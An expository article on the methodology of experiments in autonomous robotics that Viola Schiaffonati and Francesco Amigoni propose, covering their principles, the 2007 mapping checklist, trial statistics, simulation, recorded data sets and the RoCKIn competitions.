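# Viola Schiaffonati and Francesco Amigoni on good experimental methodology in autonomous robotics

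## The call for better robot experiments and the principles behind it

An autonomous robot operates without continuous human control, often in surroundings that its designers cannot fully predict. Examples include planetary rovers and household service robots. Since 2009 the philosopher Viola Schiaffonati and the roboticist Francesco Amigoni have argued that experiments with such robots should meet standards taken from the natural sciences. Both work at the Politecnico di Milano, whose staff page *Schiaffonati Viola* lists her as professor of logic and philosophy of science in the department of electronics, information and bioengineering.

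In *Simulations Used as Experiments in Autonomous Mobile Robotics*, Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Monica Reggiani of the University of Padua observe that roboticists who report an "experiment" usually mean a demonstration that their system does its job or outperforms its rivals. They offer this as an impression of the field, without a count. Amigoni and Schiaffonati note in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics* that people across computing commonly treat "demonstration" and "experiment" as synonyms. A successful demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but it gives no failure rate and no basis for predicting how the same robot will perform in another building.

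### Robots that make maps

Schiaffonati and Amigoni took their early examples from localization and mapping. Localization means estimating a robot's pose (its position and the direction it faces) on a map, and mapping means building that map from what the robot perceives at different poses. Each process needs the other's result, so engineers treat them together as simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). A typical robot combines laser measurements of the distance to nearby walls with odometry, an estimate of its movement based on how far its wheels have turned. Small errors in both add up, so after a long circuit of corridors the robot may be back at its starting point while its map shows it somewhere else.

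An experimenter needs ground truth to judge the finished map. Ground truth is an independent record of the correct answer, such as the true floor plan or hand-measured positions of landmarks. Without one, experimenters often just look at the map and decide whether it seems right. A benchmark fixes the task, the data or conditions, and the scoring method. The European project Rawseeds, for instance, defined a benchmark problem as a precise description of a task, a collection of raw sensor recordings and a method for rating the output. Any group can run its own program on the same recordings and compare scores.

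### Who started the discussion

Amigoni and Schiaffonati joined a debate that others had started. EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, held a workshop on benchmarks in Palermo in March 2006, and Angel del Pobil of Universitat Jaume I in Spain organised a second that October. In the second workshop's lecture notes, *Benchmarks in Robotics Research* (Behnke, Bonarini and colleagues, 2006), del Pobil wrote that claims about a robot's performance were typically "intrinsically unverifiable", either because nobody else had the system or because the paper left out the details. Del Pobil added, without giving figures, that such papers then became the state of the art and that reviewers rejected more thorough work on the grounds that the problem was already solved. In the same notes, Sven Behnke of the University of Freiburg objected to "proof by video", because a robot that works once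 on film may fail the next time or when conditions are slightly less controlled. Researchers from the Politecnico di Milano contributed to the programme, but Amigoni and Schiaffonati were not among them.

Amigoni made his first proposal a year later, without Schiaffonati. In *Good experimental methodologies for robotic mapping*, Amigoni, Gasparini and Gini (2007) listed issues that anyone validating a mapping method should address, and applied the list to their own mapping system. The joint programme began in 2009, when Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati published *An insightful comparison between experiments in mobile robotics and in science* in a special issue of the journal *Autonomous Robots*. They examined seventeen papers on localization and mapping against principles drawn from the history and philosophy of science. They offered this as a contribution toward a methodology rather than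 a finished one.

Meanwhile a permanent group had formed around the workshops, the EURON special interest group on good experimental methodology. Fabio Bonsignorio, founder of the company Heron Robots, coordinated it, with del Pobil and John Hallam of the University of Southern Denmark as co-chairs. The year of its founding is uncertain. Bonsignorio gives 2008 in Robohub's *Replicable and measureable robotics research* (2016). But the 2009 paper cites the group's guidelines under 2007, and Bonsignorio, Hallam and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Experiments in Robotics Research*, list them once under 2007 and once under 2008. The guidelines' file name marks them as a beta version, so most likely a draft circulated in 2007, and 2008 is the date of the group's formal start or of the edited report. A technical committee of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, followed in 2009.

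The chairs of these two bodies ran the workshops, and in 2010 they counted more than ten related events in five years. The surviving records do not show Amigoni or Schiaffonati organising any of them. Bonsignorio and colleagues thank Amigoni and Reggiani for taking part in the discussions, and Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Mario Verdicchio contributed a survey paper to the 2012 workshop that Bonsignorio announced in *Conditions for Replicable Experiments and Performance Comparison in Robotics Research*. Amigoni and Schiaffonati's role was to supply arguments, and the 2010 workshop paper cites the 2009 article and repeats several of its sentences nearly word for word. The two published a chapter on simulation in 2010, and in 2014 they edited a book on experimental techniques in computer engineering, which contains Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio's *Good experimental methodologies for autonomous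 robotics* (2014).

### What a controlled experiment is

Amigoni and colleagues start their 2009 argument from the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century. They define an experiment as a controlled experience in which the experimenter observes and intervenes to support a particular hypothesis. Somebody who looks at a drop of water through a microscope is only observing, but somebody who first adds a chemical reagent to colour the microorganisms can claim to be experimenting. The experimenter controls outside factors by keeping them constant or by ensuring that they do not affect the relationship under study. Laboratories exist to create this artificial situation.

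In that definition, an experiment is set up "to support" a hypothesis, which sounds rather like the demonstrations the authors were complaining about. In his later lecture slides, *Using Competitions and Simulations for Robotics Experiments*, Amigoni gives the same definition with "to test" instead, which fits the argument better.

Their model is Galileo Galilei's work on falling bodies. Galileo chose two quantities, the distance *d* a body falls and the time *t* it takes, and ignored others, including air resistance. He asked whether a constant mathematical relation holds between the two, and found that *d* is proportional to *t*², so a body falling for twice as long covers four times the distance. The result is universal, but it depends on choosing what to measure and what to ignore. Amigoni and colleagues regard that choice, together with the ability to isolate the chosen factors, as central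 to any successful experiment.

Engineers run algorithms to find out whether they are correct and how well they perform, with theory in the background, whereas a physicist's experiment may confirm a theory, overturn one, or reveal a phenomenon that calls for a new one. Engineering methodology is accordingly a sequence of steps, from stating the goal and choosing the factors to analysing the data and reporting the results. Amigoni and colleagues think this sequence is useful but insufficient, because an experimental methodology is more than a procedure that leads safely to the expected result. They add that mobile robotics lacked even the procedure. Researchers worked in a "do-it-yourself" fashion, under pressure to publish and with real machines that take a long time to test.

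The simulation paper gives the clearest reason for looking to physics even though robots are products of engineering. The most advanced robots are so complex that even their makers can hardly predict their behaviour. A wheeled robot programmed to go forward 50 cm may travel somewhat more or less than that because its wheels slip, the ground is rough or its motors are slightly off. Amigoni and Schiaffonati later attributed this unpredictability both to the interplay of sensors, motors and software inside the robot and to the robot's interaction with a physical environment that often includes people. A designer who knows every component must therefore still find out what the whole machine does, and in this respect resembles a scientist studying a natural system.

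The argument has little force for a factory arm that repeats one movement inside a cage, because the designer can answer most questions in advance by calculation, but it has a good deal of force for a robot that has to find its way through a crowded street.

### Three principles

Amigoni and colleagues draw three principles from the practice of physics. They think these principles are so deeply rooted there that nobody bothers to state them.

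Comparison has a broad and a narrow meaning. Broadly, researchers should know what others in the field have already done, both to avoid repeating uninteresting experiments and to find out which questions are worth asking. Narrowly, they should document their results thoroughly enough for later researchers to compare new results with them accurately. This is difficult because two groups may program the same algorithm differently, run it on different data and time it on different computers. Schiaffonati and Amigoni add a rule of sincerity, which requires researchers to report anything strange that happened. Their example is the discovery of Neptune, which depended on observers reporting that the orbit of Uranus disagreed with the one calculated from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was responsible and worked out where it should be, and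 in 1846 astronomers found it almost exactly there.

The second principle combines reproducibility and repeatability, which people often confuse. A result is reproducible if other experimenters can obtain it when they start from the same initial conditions, use the same type of instruments and adopt the same techniques. It is repeatable if it holds over a number of trials, at different times and in different places, and so is not due to chance. Schiaffonati and Amigoni here follow the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that scientists hardly ever repeat an experiment literally unless they do not believe the result. They usually try to improve the experiment by reducing noise or making finer measurements.

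Cold fusion illustrates both requirements. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told the press, before their paper was out, that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment. They said they had measured more heat than any non-nuclear process could explain, and they took the absence of neutrons as proof of a new kind of reaction. The paper had five references, three of them to their own earlier work. It failed on reproducibility because it lacked the detail another laboratory would need to set up the same experiment, and on repeatability because it lacked adequate evidence that the heat appeared systematically from trial to trial. By their own account, the two chemists had worked on the subject in secret for five years, so they had gone without criticism that might have caught their mistakes. Their report resembles a robot video in giving outsiders no means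 of checking it, although the robot in a video really did perform the task on that occasion, whereas the claimed fusion did not stand up at all.

The third principle is justification and explanation. All the data must support the conclusions, and the experimenter must explain the data as well as collect them. Few single experiments decide between theories, so the authors ask what entitles a physicist to believe a result, and they again draw on Hacking for answers. One reason to believe a result is intervention. If a biologist injects fluid into a cell, expecting the cell to change colour, and then sees the change through the microscope, the biologist gains confidence in the microscope. Another reason is independent confirmation. Microscopes that work on different physical principles show the same pattern, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all produced the same error.

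The 2009 paper lists seven further strategies and mistakenly credits the whole set to Hacking. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (2002), Allan Franklin calls Hacking's answer correct but incomplete and adds the seven for cases where only one type of apparatus exists or intervention is impractical. They include checking the apparatus on a known phenomenon, ruling out other explanations one by one, and statistical argument. Some carry over to robots fairly easily. A mapping team could first run its program in a corridor that someone has already measured, or build the same map twice with different sensors. Franklin warns that no strategy or combination of strategies guarantees a correct result, and Amigoni and colleagues repeat the warning.

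### Loose definitions and a missing theory

The authors do not use their own definitions consistently. They define reproducibility by sameness of conditions, instruments and techniques, but when they discuss published mapping papers, they apply the term to cases where readers can carry out "similar experiments" that lead to the same conclusions. A few paragraphs later they use repeatability to mean reaching the same conclusions in similar but not identical settings, and they refer back to the earlier definition as though it matched. They also write that sharing code and data allows repeatability, although it chiefly allows somebody else to obtain the same result. The original definitions also leave unclear whether one team may carry out all the trials that repeatability requires.

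Other fields use these terms differently, which adds to the confusion. In metrology, the science of measurement, repeatability normally refers to results that the same operator obtains with the same instrument in the same place over a short time, and a change of place or operator falls under reproducibility. The 2009 paper gives "different places" nearly the opposite role. Bonsignorio and colleagues point out that researchers in management and economics often regard exact repetition as a limiting case, and call a finding not replicable only when it clearly fails across several varied set-ups. The distinction still holds, but the labels alone are not enough to convey it. Experimenters are clearer when they state who ran the trials, how many there were, where they took place, and which parts of the robot and its software stayed the same.

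The other, deeper difficulty is that in robotics, as the authors acknowledge in their conclusion, "it is not clear what plays the role of theory". Two of Franklin's seven strategies require a well-confirmed theory, either of the phenomenon or of the apparatus. Roboticists may have a theory of the apparatus, since the working of a laser scanner is well understood, but they have no comparable theory of how a given robot will behave in a given building. Without one, it is also harder to control an experiment. Galileo had some idea of what to leave out, but a roboticist who does not know whether glass doors, long corridors or passers-by will matter cannot say which of them to hold fixed. Amigoni and Schiaffonati later allowed for this situation with what they call explorative experiments, which test an artifact without a guiding theory and without full control from the start.

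Bonsignorio was still asking in 2016 what a theory in robotics might be, but he and his colleagues had already tried another approach in the 2010 workshop paper, where they proposed biology as a model alongside physics. Mendel's laws apply only to species that reproduce sexually, yet biology is still a science. A law of robotics could likewise be a statement of probability about wheeled robots that map with laser scanners, for example, or perhaps about something narrower. This is a less demanding standard for theory than Galileo's example, but it requires experimenters to specify the robot, the task and the environment to which each conclusion applies.

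## How to plan and report a robot experiment

The 2007 checklist by Amigoni, Gasparini and Gini is a first practical version of this advice. They based *Good experimental methodologies for robotic mapping* on a survey of twenty methods, including one of their own, that build maps from line segments. These methods convert each laser scan into segments that represent walls and furniture, then work out where the scan fits on the existing map.

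Outsiders could seldom have repeated the published tests. In the survey's table, two of the twenty teams used public data, two compared their method with another, and four gave the values of their parameters, the adjustable settings of the program. The authors' own method is among the two with public data and the four with parameter values. Both teams that made comparisons used earlier methods that they had extended or improved. Seventeen teams judged their maps at least partly by eye, and only one calculated how far its map was from a ground-truth map. Nine of the twenty papers in the table lack a test on a closed loop, a route that brings the robot back to a place it has already mapped, although the authors write that only a few do.

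### The 2007 checklist

The first three items should let other researchers repeat an experiment, and the remaining four should let them judge the result and compare it with other results.

1. Apply the system to publicly available data.
2. State the parameter values.
3. Show some experiments in which the system performs badly.
4. Give full data about the maps: the size of the environment, the number of line segments, the time needed to build the map, and the displacement between scans (how far the robot moved from one to the next).
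5. Show how the system behaves with different parameter values.
6. Show the map from a closed loop.
7. Where a ground-truth map exists, measure how far the produced map lies from it, for example with the Hausdorff metric.

The Hausdorff distance between two maps is the largest distance from any point on either map to the nearest point on the other, so a single stray line can determine the score. The number of segments gives a rough check on whether a map makes sense. If a program needs 1,000 segments for an empty corridor five metres long, something is wrong. Displacement matters because scans taken close together are easier to match, though a robot then needs more of them to cover a building.

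The authors call many of these items obvious and the list incomplete. The list has no item on the number of trials, testing in more than one building or running a rival method. They encourage researchers to release their code, but only in passing.

### The checklist applied to one building

They then applied the list to their own system, using a public data set of about 115,000 laser scans. A wheeled robot had recorded the scans while driving around the first floor of the Gates Computer Science Building at Stanford for 30 minutes. The program uses the angles between pairs of line segments as landmarks. It turns and shifts a new scan so that one of its angles lies on an equal angle in the map, adds up the length of wall that coincides, and keeps the placement with the highest total. It treats two points as coinciding if they are less than 10 mm apart, and two angles as equal if they differ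 by less than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

To find out how much these values matter, the authors picked three pairs of scans at random and varied the tolerances. The program matched all three pairs correctly with a point tolerance anywhere from 3 to 13 mm and an angle tolerance from 0.16 to 1.53 radians. The upper angle limit is about 88 degrees, at which even very different angles count as equal, so the later scoring step probably explains why such a wide range worked. The authors also show two other pairs that the program matched poorly. One matched better at 2 mm than at 9 mm, although 2 mm is outside the range that worked for the three test pairs. The other matched better at 0.33 radians than at 0.2, the value they had chosen.

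They built maps of four parts of the floor and joined them into a global map:

| Map | Scans | Area | Line segments | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 | 20 × 15 m | 673 | 12.2 s |
| B | 67 | 25 × 10 m | 552 | 8.9 s |
| C | 31 | 13 × 10 m | 296 | 1.1 s |
| D | 137 | 33 × 15 m | 1,025 | 143.5 s |
| Global | not given | 45 × 50 m | 2,401 | 372.5 s |

The average displacement was 0.25 m in all four partial maps. After a loop of 50 m in map A, the end of the loop missed its starting point by about 0.5 m, or 1%, which the authors consider reasonable for a space of that size. Most segments were noise. When the authors discarded those shorter than 300 mm, the total for the four partial maps fell from 2,546 to 652.

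Because the paper reports these figures, readers can check its conclusions. The paper says that the system can run in real time because it adds a scan in less than a second on average. That holds for three of the maps, but map D took slightly more than a second per scan. Map D also took sixteen times as long as map B, with only about twice as many scans, so the system might well be too slow to map a larger building in real time.

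The example meets the items on public data, parameter values, map data and the closed loop. It only partly meets two others, because it varies the tolerances on three pairs of scans rather than on whole maps, and shows poor results only for pairs. It includes no numerical check against ground truth, which the checklist excuses where no true map is available, and no comparison with a rival method. The tolerances were chosen by trying them on scans from the same data set, so the test gives little evidence of how well they would work on other data. The four maps use 294 of the 115,000 scans, but the example gives no selection method, so another team could repeat the experiment in outline but could not rebuild the same maps.

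### Purpose, data and measures

The 2009 survey by Amigoni and colleagues examined both the planning and the reporting of experiments in seventeen localization and mapping papers. Together the papers satisfied the three principles well, but almost no single paper satisfied them all. Each team had attended to the aspects that suited its needs at the time. These findings are an informed judgment rather than a count, because Amigoni and colleagues chose the sample, included a paper by Amigoni, and published no scores for individual papers. The steps below follow the order in which an experimenter makes the decisions.

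The purpose of an experiment comes first, because different aims need different experiments. The surveyed teams wanted to show that a system works, to show that it works better than others, or to learn its strengths and limits, and most mixed these aims. Showing that a system is better requires comparing it with a rival under equal conditions, while finding its limits requires making conditions worse until the robot fails. Much of the practical advice comes from David Johnson's *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* (2001). Johnson suggests spending the first half of the available time on exploratory runs, and only then fixing the program and designing the main experiment. Experimenters who skip this stage risk running the full series before they know what to record, and then having to run it again.

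The team next has to choose its data. Recordings from its own laboratory can show that a system works there, but nobody else can run a competing system on them unless the team publishes them. Using one place also tempts the team to tune its program to that place. Amigoni and colleagues therefore ask for several kinds of environment, such as offices, crowded streets and car parks. A high score on a single benchmark can disappear when conditions change. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Models that scored above 90% on a widely used benchmark fell to 0.0% when the experimenters changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Small tests can also mislead. Johnson once concluded from lists of 200 items that a method for packing items into bins did 5.6% worse than the best possible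 packing. Later experiments with 100,000 items or more indicated that the gap vanishes as the lists grow, and a mathematical proof confirmed this.

Measures of a mapping system cover either efficiency or quality. Efficiency measures include computing time, memory and the number of iterations. Amigoni and colleagues ask teams to describe the computer when they report running time, and would not decide a comparison on a difference of less than a second. Quality measures include the map's distance from ground truth, whether its rooms and corridors connect correctly, and whether a robot can navigate with it. A team that measures only efficiency or only quality can hide a poor trade-off, since a very accurate map may take far longer to build.

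For tasks that a robot either completes or does not, the experimenter must define success in advance. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall three members of their group watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over on the table. Two called the attempt a failure and one called it a success. They recommend that one person write the criterion and another apply it, because the second person will notice gaps in the wording.

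### Parameters and rival methods

A mapping program with different settings is in effect a different program, so if a paper omits the settings, nobody else can run the method that produced its results. Johnson objects in particular to authors who choose settings by hand for each test and explain only that they found them "after experimentation". The reported running time then leaves out the time they spent searching. Under Johnson's rule, anyone who uses different settings for different cases must adjust them by a defined procedure, describe that procedure, and include its running time in the results.

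Parameters remain a problem in mapping. *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), a survey of systems that also label the objects they map, reports that performance depends so heavily on implementation and tuning that even a shared data set often does not allow a fair comparison. One remedy is to forbid retuning. *KISS-SLAM* (2025) tests its mapping system with a single configuration on every data set and counts how many parameters had to be changed in rival systems to get their results. It does not try to count all parameters, because programmers fix some of them in the code, where users never see them.

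Amigoni and colleagues take from Johnson three ways to compare a new algorithm with an old one, in descending order of preference:

1. Run the code from the earlier experiments.
2. Write a comparable implementation from the published description.
3. Set the new results beside the published figures.

Running the original code removes differences in programming and hardware, provided the code matches its published description. Johnson has often found that it does not. A new implementation tests whether the description is sufficient, but a team may program the rival method carelessly or give it poor settings. Several early papers dismissed simulated annealing, a general search method, after trials with settings that cut the search short. It did very well on the same problems once later experimenters gave it enough time. Comparing with published figures is the last choice, though Johnson thinks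 even a rough comparison is better than none. Most of the comparisons in the 2009 survey seem to use new implementations, though the papers often leave this unclear.

### Trials and spread

If a robot succeeds in a proportion *p* of *n* independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For five successes in ten trials, the margin is about 30 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* (2026), which presents a benchmark for general-purpose robot programs, recommends at least 100 trials per task for interpreting results on single tasks. At the same success rate, 100 trials reduce the margin to about 10 points.

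A perfect record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A robot with failure rate *q* completes *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest plausible failure rate, *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives this rate as 13.9% after 20 flawless trials and 5.8% after 50.

Few teams run enough trials to detect small differences in performance. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) examined thirteen papers on vision-language-action models and found that they typically report 10 to 20 trials per condition. None gives confidence intervals or a paired statistical test. Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company and was proposing a new benchmark, but readers can easily check the trial counts. Running many trials takes a lot of work, since someone has to reset the scene and repair the robot. Grading partial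 progress can reduce the number needed. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, a difference that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish can take 18 when the score is continuous.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding program that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. If they had tested one program before the move and a rival after it, they could have mistaken the effect of the room for a difference between the programs. They recommend alternating the programs within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running.

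The report should then give the number of trials, the average and the spread. Percentages alone are not enough. In a pancake-flipping task, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded 15 successes in 18 trials for one program and 11 in 17 for another, and calculated an 11% probability that the second was better. With ten times as many trials and nearly the same percentages, that probability would be close to zero.

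Reporting only the best run is worse than reporting too few runs, because the best run comes from the tail of the distribution and other teams are unlikely to obtain it. Johnson allows one exception. If users will run a program *k* times and keep the best answer, the experimenter may evaluate that whole procedure, including the time for all *k* runs. This seldom helps in mapping, since a user without ground truth cannot tell which map is best. Runs can also be selected in less obvious ways. *Praxist* (2026) compares mapping methods using one accepted run for each method on each of fourteen recordings. It discloses that several recordings were rerun and that no rule for which run to accept was fixed beforehand. By contrast, *Benchmarking Egocentric Visual-Inertial SLAM at City Scale* (2025) ran each system three times on every recording and published standard deviations.

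Amigoni had followed much of this advice in his 2008 paper *Experimental Evaluation of Some Exploration Strategies for Mobile Robots*, which compared four ways for a robot to decide where to go next while mapping an unknown space. One moved at random, one went wherever it expected to see most, and two also weighed how far the robot would have to travel. Amigoni had helped devise one of these last two. He ran 600 simulated trials in three environments, ten for each combination of settings, and started every strategy from the same random positions. In a large open space, with the longest exploration and the shorter sensor range, his strategy travelled 4,312.5 units on average (standard deviation 284.4), compared with 4,767.8 (standard deviation 474.2) for its closest rival. But statistical tests on the data from that environment found no significant difference between the two, and the rival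 travelled slightly less in a space full of obstacles, so Amigoni left open which was better.

### Failures and explanations

Amigoni and colleagues want journals and conferences to accept papers with negative results, which they rarely found in the literature at the time. A failure shows the limits within which a conclusion holds. Of the seventeen papers they reviewed, they praise one by Giorgio Grisetti, Cyrill Stachniss and Wolfram Burgard, who described situations in which their program failed to match scans. A buyer who knows about these situations can avoid them, and another researcher who runs into one will not mistake the failure for a programming error.

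Johnson gives a practical reason for the sincerity rule. If authors do not comment on an odd result, readers will wonder whether it is a discovery or a typing error. Amigoni's 2008 study, for example, lists an average distance of 66,626.7 for the random strategy with the shortest sensor range in the office environment. This is about 35 times the figure for the next worst strategy, and the text does not comment on it. It is most likely a misprint, but a reader cannot be certain.

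The last step is to explain the result. Johnson describes researchers who declared two algorithms equally good because each won half the time. They overlooked that one won only on the small problems, while the other won on the large ones by a margin that grew with problem size. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give a similar example with robots. Two programs for placing an energy bar on a tray succeeded 13 and 14 times out of 20, which is no real difference. But the first program's failures mostly came from not grasping the bar or dropping it, while the second always picked it up and sometimes put it in the wrong place. Their developers have different faults to fix, which the success rates alone don't show.

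Explaining results is harder for robots than for algorithms because experimenters cannot always test one component alone. Amigoni and colleagues note that a mapping module usually runs inside a complete robot, so a good or bad map may be due to another component, such as the one that matches scans. To attribute a result to the mapping module, an experimenter has to keep the other components the same or exchange them one at a time. Timing each phase of the program separately, as several of the surveyed teams did, at least shows which phases account for its speed.

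### The ground-truth paradox

The strongest evidence for a map is its agreement with ground truth, but Amigoni and colleagues point out what they call a paradox in this test. If an experimenter has the true map of a building, somebody has already solved the mapping problem there. People need mapping robots for places without a true map, where this check is impossible. Johnson had made the same complaint about algorithms that find approximate solutions, which authors like to test on problems with known optimal answers even though the algorithms exist for problems too hard to solve exactly.

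This is a sampling problem, not a contradiction. Success in measured buildings is evidence about unmeasured ones to the extent that the two are alike, and the measured ones are probably smaller and tidier. Amigoni and colleagues make this connection too, writing that nobody knows how to choose a representative sample of environments.

Several tests don't require a complete true map. Javier Minguez, Luis Montesano and Florent Lamiraux matched each laser scan against a displaced copy of itself, so they knew the correct displacement in advance, but two real scans of the same place are never that similar. Paul Newman and colleagues had a robot explore and then return to its starting point, and measured how far off it ended up. A closed loop allows a similar check anywhere, but a map with every distance 5% too long would still close perfectly. In the city-scale benchmark, the experimenters measured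 accuracy at 483 control points with known positions.

A newer approach evaluates maps without ground truth. In *Self-supervised quality evaluation of grid maps without ground truth*, Artan, Castellano-Quero and colleagues (2026) argue that comparison with a true map is useful mostly in benchmarks and competitions, and that people who deploy robots need something else. They train a neural network to compress and then redraw small patches of a map. The network learns the most common patterns, such as straight walls, and redraws unusual patches badly. By default, the program marks the worst 5% of cells for a person to inspect. On maps of offices and warehouses, it picked out doubled walls, clutter and thinly scanned areas. But the method depends on most of the map being right. The network would learn an error that recurs throughout a building as a normal pattern, and it might miss a slight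 bend in a long corridor because it examines only small patches. Artan and colleagues also had to judge most of their results by eye.

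## Choosing where to test: simulators, recorded data, competitions and new environments

A simulator avoids the ground-truth paradox because the program that contains the simulated building also contains its true map. A team can run hundreds of simulated trials without recharging a battery. How much those trials reveal about a real building depends on the simulator's model.

### Simulation

In their paper on simulation, Amigoni and colleagues define a simulation as a model plus its execution. A scale model of a bridge, built to show buyers the final shape, is only a model. It becomes a simulation if engineers put it outdoors to see how its materials withstand the weather, because the surroundings then act on it and it changes over time. In robotics, a computer usually executes the model, which has to include the robot's movement, sensors and control program, as well as its contact with the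 surroundings.

A simulation is not in itself an experiment. A researcher who simulates protein folding to study a gene is using the simulation as part of an experiment, but a pilot training in a flight simulator is not testing a hypothesis. In his lecture slides, Amigoni adds that an experiment needs a purpose, such as confirming or rejecting a theory, and an interpretation of the results.

Simulators used this way help with all three principles. They make comparisons fairer because experimenters can test two path-planning programs with obstacles of the same shape, size and position, and measure running time and memory in the same way. Amigoni and colleagues expect the largest benefit for reproducibility and repeatability, since nobody has to repair hardware between runs and a team can easily move its tests from an office to a crowded street. Simulators also make conclusions easier to justify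 because experimenters can vary the settings and check every map against ground truth.

Repeated runs in a simulator sample only the variation that its programmers built in. A thousand runs can show that a result is not due to chance under the simulator's model of noise, but every run shares any mistake in that model. Amigoni and colleagues see the greatest risk in how the simulator models the robot's contact with the world, where wheels slip and sensors misread. If the simulator gets this contact wrong, the results do not carry over to real robots. They suggest that this is why simulation was already common around 2010 for legged robots, whose mechanics engineers could model well, and rare for robot vision, where light and shadow were hard to reproduce. Wheeled robots were in between.

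Luperto, Castelli and Amigoni (2021), in *Predicting Performance of SLAM Algorithms*, later measured the gap between simulation and reality by comparing real robots with simulated copies in an industrial hall, both empty and furnished, and in their own laboratory. The simulated position errors were within about 18% of the real ones, so their simulator is a reasonable substitute for the real robot when measuring how far its position estimate drifts. But it underestimated errors in the robot's direction, giving only between a third and two thirds of the real values. Luperto and his colleagues point to the state of the wheels and the slipperiness of the floor, which their virtual robot's odometry ignores.

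In his slides, Amigoni asks why anybody should trust a simulated experiment in a published paper. The pragmatic answer is that the reviewers found it convincing. Better reasons are that the modelling technique has worked before, that its output fits accepted data, that it has led to correct predictions, or that people have used it to build things that work.

### Recorded data

Amigoni and colleagues place public recordings on a continuum between simulation and real experiments. A recording resembles a simulation with a very precise model, because it preserves what real sensors registered in a real building. It also resembles a real experiment in which one group collects the data and another processes them later, somewhere else.

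The Rawseeds project built its benchmarks on such recordings. A benchmark problem combines a task, data and a rating method. A benchmark solution adds a detailed description of an algorithm (possibly with its code), the algorithm's complete output, and the scores for that output. Publishing the full output lets other researchers recalculate the scores or apply a new measure, but without the code they cannot run the algorithm on other data.

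Recordings contain only what the sensors registered along the robot's path, a limit that better documentation cannot remove. A program that decides where to go next would need measurements from places the robot never visited. In his slides, Amigoni therefore calls recordings "not useful for closed-loop systems", meaning systems whose actions change what they perceive next. *Task-driven SLAM Benchmarking For Robot Navigation* (2024) points out that service robots often map a building first and then work in it for a long time, while the usual benchmark replays each recording once. It proposes having a robot drive to the same places over several rounds and measuring how consistently it arrives at the same pose.

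Many recordings are also poorly documented. Luperto and colleagues note that most public data sets lack ground truth, and that teams usually record them in small, controlled spaces. The industrial hall recordings included the robot's true path but not the specifications of its laser scanner or the accuracy of its odometry, so the authors had to infer the scanner's field of view from the raw scans and guess the odometry error.

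### Competitions

At a competition, robots have to work outside their makers' laboratory, on a fixed date and under rules somebody else wrote, and the teams share the cost of an elaborate test site. But competition scores usually reflect the performance of a whole robot, whereas an experiment tests a specific hypothesis, usually about one or a few abilities. If a robot loses, its score may not show which part was at fault.

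RoCKIn, a European project, tried to bring the two closer together. *Competitions for Benchmarking* (Amigoni, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2015), which Schiaffonati co-wrote, describes the project's two scenarios. In one, robots help an elderly woman called Granny Annie in her apartment. In the other, they handle parts in a medium-sized factory. The rule books specify the test sites down to the wall materials and the plants, so other groups can rebuild them, but teams may choose their own robots and sensors. The organisers reasoned that a capability is stable if robots demonstrate it despite differences in what the rules leave open.

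A task benchmark tests a complete robot on a job such as bringing Granny Annie the right object. A functionality benchmark tests one subsystem, such as object recognition, and limits the influence of the others. This separation matters because failures elsewhere can lower a subsystem's score. In the older RoboCup@Home competition, for example, teams had low average navigation scores partly because a robot could earn some of the navigation points only after completing another task. In RoCKIn's object recognition test, people positioned the robot beforehand, so poor driving could not lower its score.

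A computer called a RefBox automated much of the scoring. In the object recognition test it chose the objects at random, gave the start signal and waited for the robot's answers. It could not yet detect whether a robot had hit something or grasped an object correctly. Bumping into furniture and dropping objects both incurred penalties, so people presumably still had to judge those.

Task benchmarks ranked robots first by the number of achievements, then by the fewest penalties, and then by the shortest time. Dangerous behaviour, such as hitting Granny Annie, meant disqualification. The robots in this example are invented:

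| Invented robot | Achievements (out of 5) | Penalties | Time | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 10 min | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 9 min | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 4 min | 3 |

Robot C is fast and makes no errors, but it comes last because it has one fewer achievement. The rule is easy to apply and guarantees that a robot that finishes the task beats one that does not. It also means that one extra achievement outweighs any number of collisions with furniture. The organisers considered weighting the penalties but decided this would make the ranking harder to understand.

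The first competition took place in Toulouse from 26 to 30 November 2014, with seven teams in the home scenario and three in the factory. Each team could attempt every home task five times and every factory task three times. The robots navigated well but did less well at the other parts of the tasks. In the home object recognition test, each team had four attempts at identifying ten objects, and the best attempt counted. The four teams in the results table classified 90%, 80%, 70% and 30% of the objects correctly, so first and second place differed by one object.

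Speech understanding was harder. UrsusTeam, from the University of Extremadura in Spain, recognised the action in a command (such as "go" or "put") more often than any other team in all four runs, getting between 62% and 76% right. It correctly identified the objects and places at most 28% of the time, and only 3% in the third run. The organisers made the sentences more difficult over the first three runs and mixed them in the fourth, so the runs were not repeated trials under the same conditions. A change in a team's score may reflect the sentences rather than the robot.

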